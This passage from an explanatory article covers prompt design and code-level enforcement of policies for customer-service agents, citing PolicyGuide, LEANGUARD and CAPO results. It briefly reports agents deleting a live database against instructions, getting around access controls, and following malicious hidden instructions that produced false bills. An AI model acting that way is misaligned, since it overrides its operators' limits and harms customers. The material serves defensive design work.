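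Line 9 is harder to judge. The hotel added it because an earlier model mixed up dates, and nobody knows whether the current model does. If a test shows that the line no longer helps, the prompt becomes:

> You take bookings for a small hotel. Help guests find a room that suits them, and mention a cheaper one if it would suit them too. Check-in starts at 3 p.m. and check-out is by 11 a.m. Guests can stay until 1 p.m. free of charge if nobody is arriving in their room that day. They can cancel free of charge until 48 hours before check-in. After that, they pay for one night. Tell guests the total price and get their agreement before you charge a card. For groups of more than eight, read the group instructions first.

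This version is somewhat shorter than the old one but has more detail about late check-out. Sorting can also reveal a missing fact. For example, the limit of four people per room comes from the fire regulations, and the builder has to find out whether a baby in a cot counts towards it.

The method applies common sense to the earlier findings, and it's untested as a whole. Two builders could reasonably sort the same line differently.

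### Why an invariant needs more than a reminder

The new prompt still asks the agent to get the guest's agreement before charging a card, but a request can't guarantee that the agent will comply. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls reliance on such requests "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her main example is a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions not to change anything.

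Baracaldo writes that a prompt may fail because the model makes a random error, ignores its system prompt, breaks a rule to finish a task, or follows malicious instructions hidden in a document. In one study she cites, agents took dangerous actions, such as getting around access controls, in 64.7% of runs with simulated faults such as a missing file.

Her proposal resembles the sorting method. She asks how precise a rule is and how firmly a system can enforce it. A program can enforce a list of forbidden words, but a model has to interpret "prevent hateful speech", so some uncertainty is unavoidable. She recommends firm enforcement whenever the rule is precise enough. In the hotel prompt, that would mean firmly enforcing the limit on people per room, but not the instruction to find a room that suits the guest.

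Baracaldo doesn't measure how often prompts fail, and the rate matters. If the hotel's agent got the guest's agreement 99.9% of the time, it would still charge ten guests without permission in every 10,000 bookings. That error rate would be excellent for a rule about mentioning a cheaper room but unacceptable for one about taking money. She also accepts that written rules help guide an agent, which is a reason to keep the reminder in the prompt as well as the code.

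### Four places outside the prompt

The simplest place for a rule is in a tool's parameters, the values the agent must supply to use it. The hotel's booking tool could accept only one to four people per room, and require dates, a name and a phone number. The agent could then ask for these details in any order, but it couldn't book without them.

This works only for rules that a program can check from those values. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counted such rules in the policies of τ²-bench, the customer-service test with an airline, a shop and a phone company. They made up 14 of the airline's 43 rules, none of the shop's 28 and one of the phone company's 50. The other rules depend on the conversation or on a database look-up.

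Part of the difference comes from what information the tools receive. The airline's booking tool receives the whole reservation, so a program can check it for too many passengers. The shop's tools receive little more than an order number. A builder could let a program check more rules by having the agent supply more information in each call.

Long instructions for an occasional job can go in a file that the agent loads when needed, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's instructions for reviewing code. The hotel's group procedure could go in such a file because most guests aren't in a group. The agent still has to recognise when it needs the file. If someone books five double rooms one at a time, the agent may never open the group instructions.

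A builder can also put a rule at the step where it applies. When the agent looks up a booking that starts tomorrow, the tool could return the details with a note: "Cancelling now costs one night. Tell the guest before you cancel." The agent then reads the note just before needing it, and it doesn't take up space in other conversations.

Finally, code can block a forbidden action. The hotel's payment tool could reject any charge unless a record shows that the guest agreed to that exact amount.

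### PolicyGuide: one instruction at a time

PolicyGuide, which Kang and colleagues presented in August 2026, is an elaborate way to give an agent guidance at the relevant step. GPT-5.4 turns a written policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition for completing it. The researchers then check the graph against the policy by hand.

A second model, the verifier, runs every time the customer writes. It starts from the last recorded position in the graph, moves forward to the first unfinished step, and sends the agent an instruction for that step. For a hotel guest who wants to cancel, the steps might be to find the booking, work out the fee, state the fee and get the guest's agreement. If the agent has worked out the fee but not mentioned it, the verifier sends an instruction to state it. Only a tool result counts as proof of eligibility, so customers can't skip a check by claiming to qualify.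 If the agent tries to change a record too early, the system removes that request and runs the verifier again.

The researchers ran GPT-5.4 on every task four times. These are the shares of tasks that it completed in all four attempts:

| Business | Without guidance | With PolicyGuide | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 62.0% | +16.0 (2.0 to 30.0) |
| Shop | 59.6% | 61.4% | +1.8 (−7.0 to 10.5) |
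| Phone company | 19.3% | 61.4% | +42.1 (31.6 to 52.6) |

The phone company probably gained most because so many of its rules depend on order. An agent has to diagnose a fault, have the customer try a repair, and then check whether it worked. The researchers counted 54% of the phone company's rules as requiring a particular order, compared with about 5% of the airline's and 4% of the shop's.

PolicyGuide also improved how well the agent followed procedure. Kang and colleagues checked 160 phone-company conversations for both the right result and the right procedure, including whether the agent diagnosed the fault before trying to fix it. The share that passed both tests was 17.5% without guidance and 56.2% with PolicyGuide.

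The researchers also tried putting the same graph in the agent's own system prompt, without a verifier. In another version, they kept the verifier but gave it the ordinary policy text instead of the graph. For the shop and the phone company, these comparisons used smaller sets of 40 tasks:

| Business | Agent alone | Graph in the agent's prompt | Verifier with policy text | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
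| Airline | 46.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 57.5% | 35.0% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Phone company | 25.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% | 67.5% |

In the shop, adding the graph to the agent's prompt lowered success by 22.5 percentage points, or nine of 40 tasks. The agent may have struggled to keep track of its place in the graph while also serving the customer. This drop is some of the most direct evidence that the same instructions can help in one place and hurt in another, but the sample is small. PolicyGuide's own lead in the shop was 15 points on these 40 tasks but less than two points on the full set of 114.

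The guidance added $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost of each conversation and increased its length from 35–45 seconds to 3–4 minutes. The hotel could get some of the benefit more cheaply by adding a note to a look-up result, but it would have to test whether the note worked.

PolicyGuide also can't guarantee compliance. After it removes one early change, it lets further attempts through until the customer writes again. It uses the same model as agent and verifier, which Baracaldo advises against. Still, when simulated customers made false claims to get something forbidden, they succeeded in 8.7% of attempts with PolicyGuide and 20.0% without it.

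### LEANGUARD: code that blocks forbidden actions

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, a paper from November, take the stricter approach. They wrote 45 rules for τ²-bench in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Whenever the agent tries to use a tool, LEANGUARD checks the request before the tool runs. It allows the request only if all of these are true:

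- At least one rule permits this kind of action.
- The request meets every requirement that applies.
- No prohibition applies.
- The program could carry out every check without an error.

Under the last condition, missing information leads to a refusal. LEANGUARD also checks the database and a log of earlier events, so the agent can't get a request approved just by stating that the customer owns an order. The researchers proved that the program applies its rules exactly as written.

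The experiment tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks under three conditions: LEANGUARD off, LEANGUARD on with a bare refusal, and LEANGUARD on with an explanation of which rule had failed and a hint for fixing the request.

| Measure | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, shop | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Success, airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
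| Success, phone company | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| Success, all tasks | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations with a forbidden change | At least 28 of 1,390 | 0 | 0 |

The guard blocked forbidden changes as intended. The overall drop in task success was statistically significant when the guard gave a bare refusal (*p* = 0.007) but not when it included an explanation (*p* = 0.21). If the differences are real, bare refusals led to about 53 fewer successful tasks while preventing forbidden changes in 28 conversations. Refusals with explanations led to about 25 fewer successful tasks.

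Explanations also helped agents recover, with 9.1% later meeting the missing requirement and completing the action, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. A builder who moves a rule into code should therefore explain the refusal in the error message, for example "The guest has not agreed to this price. State the total and ask."

The loss in the shop is probably real. When Sankar and colleagues ran one of the models four times on a smaller set of tasks, its success in the shop fell by 11.9 points even with explanations.

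### What enforcement in code cannot do

An overly strict rule probably contributed to the shop's loss. Sankar and colleagues' code let an agent modify each order only once, but the shop's policy applies that limit only to changes in the items. A customer who corrected an address and then asked for a different shirt size could therefore be wrongly refused. This rule and another that was stricter than the written policy were the only reason for 164 blocked requests.

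The proof can't prevent such mistakes because it only shows that the program follows its rules. If the hotel's code counts a baby in a cot as a fifth person, it will turn away every family of four plus a baby. If the same rule were in a prompt, the agent might at least ask a colleague.

Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into code in advance. On the airline tasks, it raised success from 86.5% to 96.9% when the agent had to refuse a forbidden change, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% when the change was allowed. It still made the agent more consistent, raising the share of all airline tasks completed in four out of four attempts from 46% to 52%.

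Broad restrictions can hurt performance much more. In a separate security test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of malicious instructions in the user's request fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on legitimate tasks barely changed at a phone company, where those tasks rarely required changing a record, so the right permissions depend on the agent's job.

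Code also covers only conditions that a program can check. No simple program can decide whether an attic room suits a guest, and LEANGUARD doesn't examine the agent's replies. In the security test, 289 attacks succeeded despite the guard. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, and no attack changed a record.

Even the rule about agreeing to a price is hard for a program to check from a conversation, because a guest might write something ambiguous like "sounds good, but is breakfast included?" In Sankar and colleagues' experiment, a separate model stood in for a confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded agreement incorrectly. The hotel could avoid the problem by showing the total price with a button to accept it.

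### Testing a rule by removing it

To find out whether the hotel still needs to repeat the dates twice, the builder can run an ablation by giving the agent the same booking requests with and without line 9.

The main difficulty is that results vary by chance from run to run. Sankar and colleagues ran their largest model on 278 tasks, once with bare refusals and once with explanations. The results differed on 73 tasks, but on 51 of those LEANGUARD hadn't blocked anything in either run, so the explanations couldn't have caused the difference.

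Suppose the hotel's agent succeeds in 80% of bookings and would succeed in 85% without line 9. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the builder needs this many independent runs of each version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15] / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the difference to 2.5 points would roughly quadruple the number of runs needed.

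Pairing, which means running both versions on the same requests, usually reduces this number because the builder can concentrate on the requests where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the share of such requests is *D*, the builder needs about 7.84 × *D* / 0.05² requests in total. That is about 470 if the versions disagree on 15% of requests. With the 26% disagreement in Sankar and colleagues' comparison, it is about 820, so pairing would help only a little.

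Repeated runs show how reliably the agent handles each request, but they don't replace testing a variety of requests. Running 45 requests 20 times each gives 900 runs that aren't independent, because an easy request will probably succeed every time.

The builder also needs separate scores for ordinary cases, rare cases and violations. If 2% of guests ask for a late check-out, 900 typical conversations will include only about 18 such requests. To test a rule about late check-outs, the builder should write a few hundred of these requests and score them separately. The builder then has to weight the scores by how common each case is, since a rule can work well in rare cases and still do more harm overall by making ordinary ones worse.

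Measuring violation rates takes the largest samples. If an agent never charges anyone without permission in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. Enforcing the rule in the payment code is often easier than doing that many runs.

Testing all ten lines separately could also produce false alarms. If none of them mattered, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one test looked significant at the 5% level. Removing all the suspected leftover fixes together takes fewer tests. If the scores don't fall, the builder can probably leave them all out, although the benefit of one deletion could offset the harm of another. If the scores fall, the builder can restore the lines one by one.

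### Searching for a prompt automatically

A program can also write and test prompts. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, August 2026) describes a search that tries to raise an agent's success while staying within set limits. In the τ²-bench experiments, the limits were on how often the agent passed a customer to a person, how many extra tool calls it made, and how long its prompt could be.

The search starts from a prompt of about 300 characters. In each round, one model summarises the agent's failures and another rewrites the most promising prompts. CAPO scores a prompt *p* as

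*J*(*p*) = *R*(*p*) − Σ λᵢ(*C*ᵢ(*p*) − τᵢ)

*R* is the success rate, *C*ᵢ is a quantity to keep low (such as extra tool calls), and τᵢ is its limit. The weight λᵢ determines how heavily the score penalises going over the limit.

Each weight starts at 1 and is adjusted after every round of the search. It rises by four times the amount by which the best prompt exceeds the limit, or falls by four times the amount by which that prompt is under it. For example, if the best prompt in the first round exceeds the limit on tool calls by 0.30, the weight rises from 1 to 2.2, and tool calls count for more in the next round. The best prompts carry over to the next round, and the search runs for up to six rounds.

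| Business and model | Success, original prompt | Success, CAPO prompt | Original met every limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5-mini | 25.0% | 45.0% | Yes |
| Airline, GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 45.0% | No |
| Shop, GPT-5-mini | 50.0% | 55.0% | No |
| Shop, GPT-5.1 | 62.5% | 62.5% | No |
| Phone company, GPT-5-mini | 40.0% | 50.0% | No |
| Phone company, GPT-5.1 | 60.0% | 75.0% | No |

CAPO's prompts met every limit in all six settings, while each of three competing search methods did so in at most one. In Dong and colleagues' results for the airline with GPT-5.1, the best prompt within the limits had a success rate ten points lower than the original's, although they write that it matched or beat the original in every setting.

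The final tests used only 20 airline tasks and 40 for each of the other businesses, so the airline gain from 25% to 45% amounts to four tasks. Some prompts also barely stayed within the limits. The airline prompt for GPT-5-mini scored 104.9 on extra tool calls, against a limit of 105, so another run of the same tasks could easily put it over.

The prompts grew to roughly 3,000 to 5,000 characters, mostly through general procedural rules. The airline prompt for GPT-5-mini requires the agent to gather the necessary details first, use a tool only when it needs one, present the options, and get confirmation before changing a booking. The agent should pass the customer to a person only if the tools and the policy offer no solution. None of the prompt's rules specifies what to do in a particular rare situation.

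The agent also had the airline's full policy, with its detailed conditions, so this result doesn't show that an agent can do without such rules. The competing methods' prompts contained similar procedural advice, so this kind of advice doesn't explain why CAPO stayed within the limits better.

Dong and colleagues tested parts of the search method but not individual lines of the prompts it produced, so some of those lines may be useless or harmful. For example, one line tells the agent to avoid unsolicited suggestions. This may save time, but at the hotel it could stop the agent from mentioning a cheaper room.
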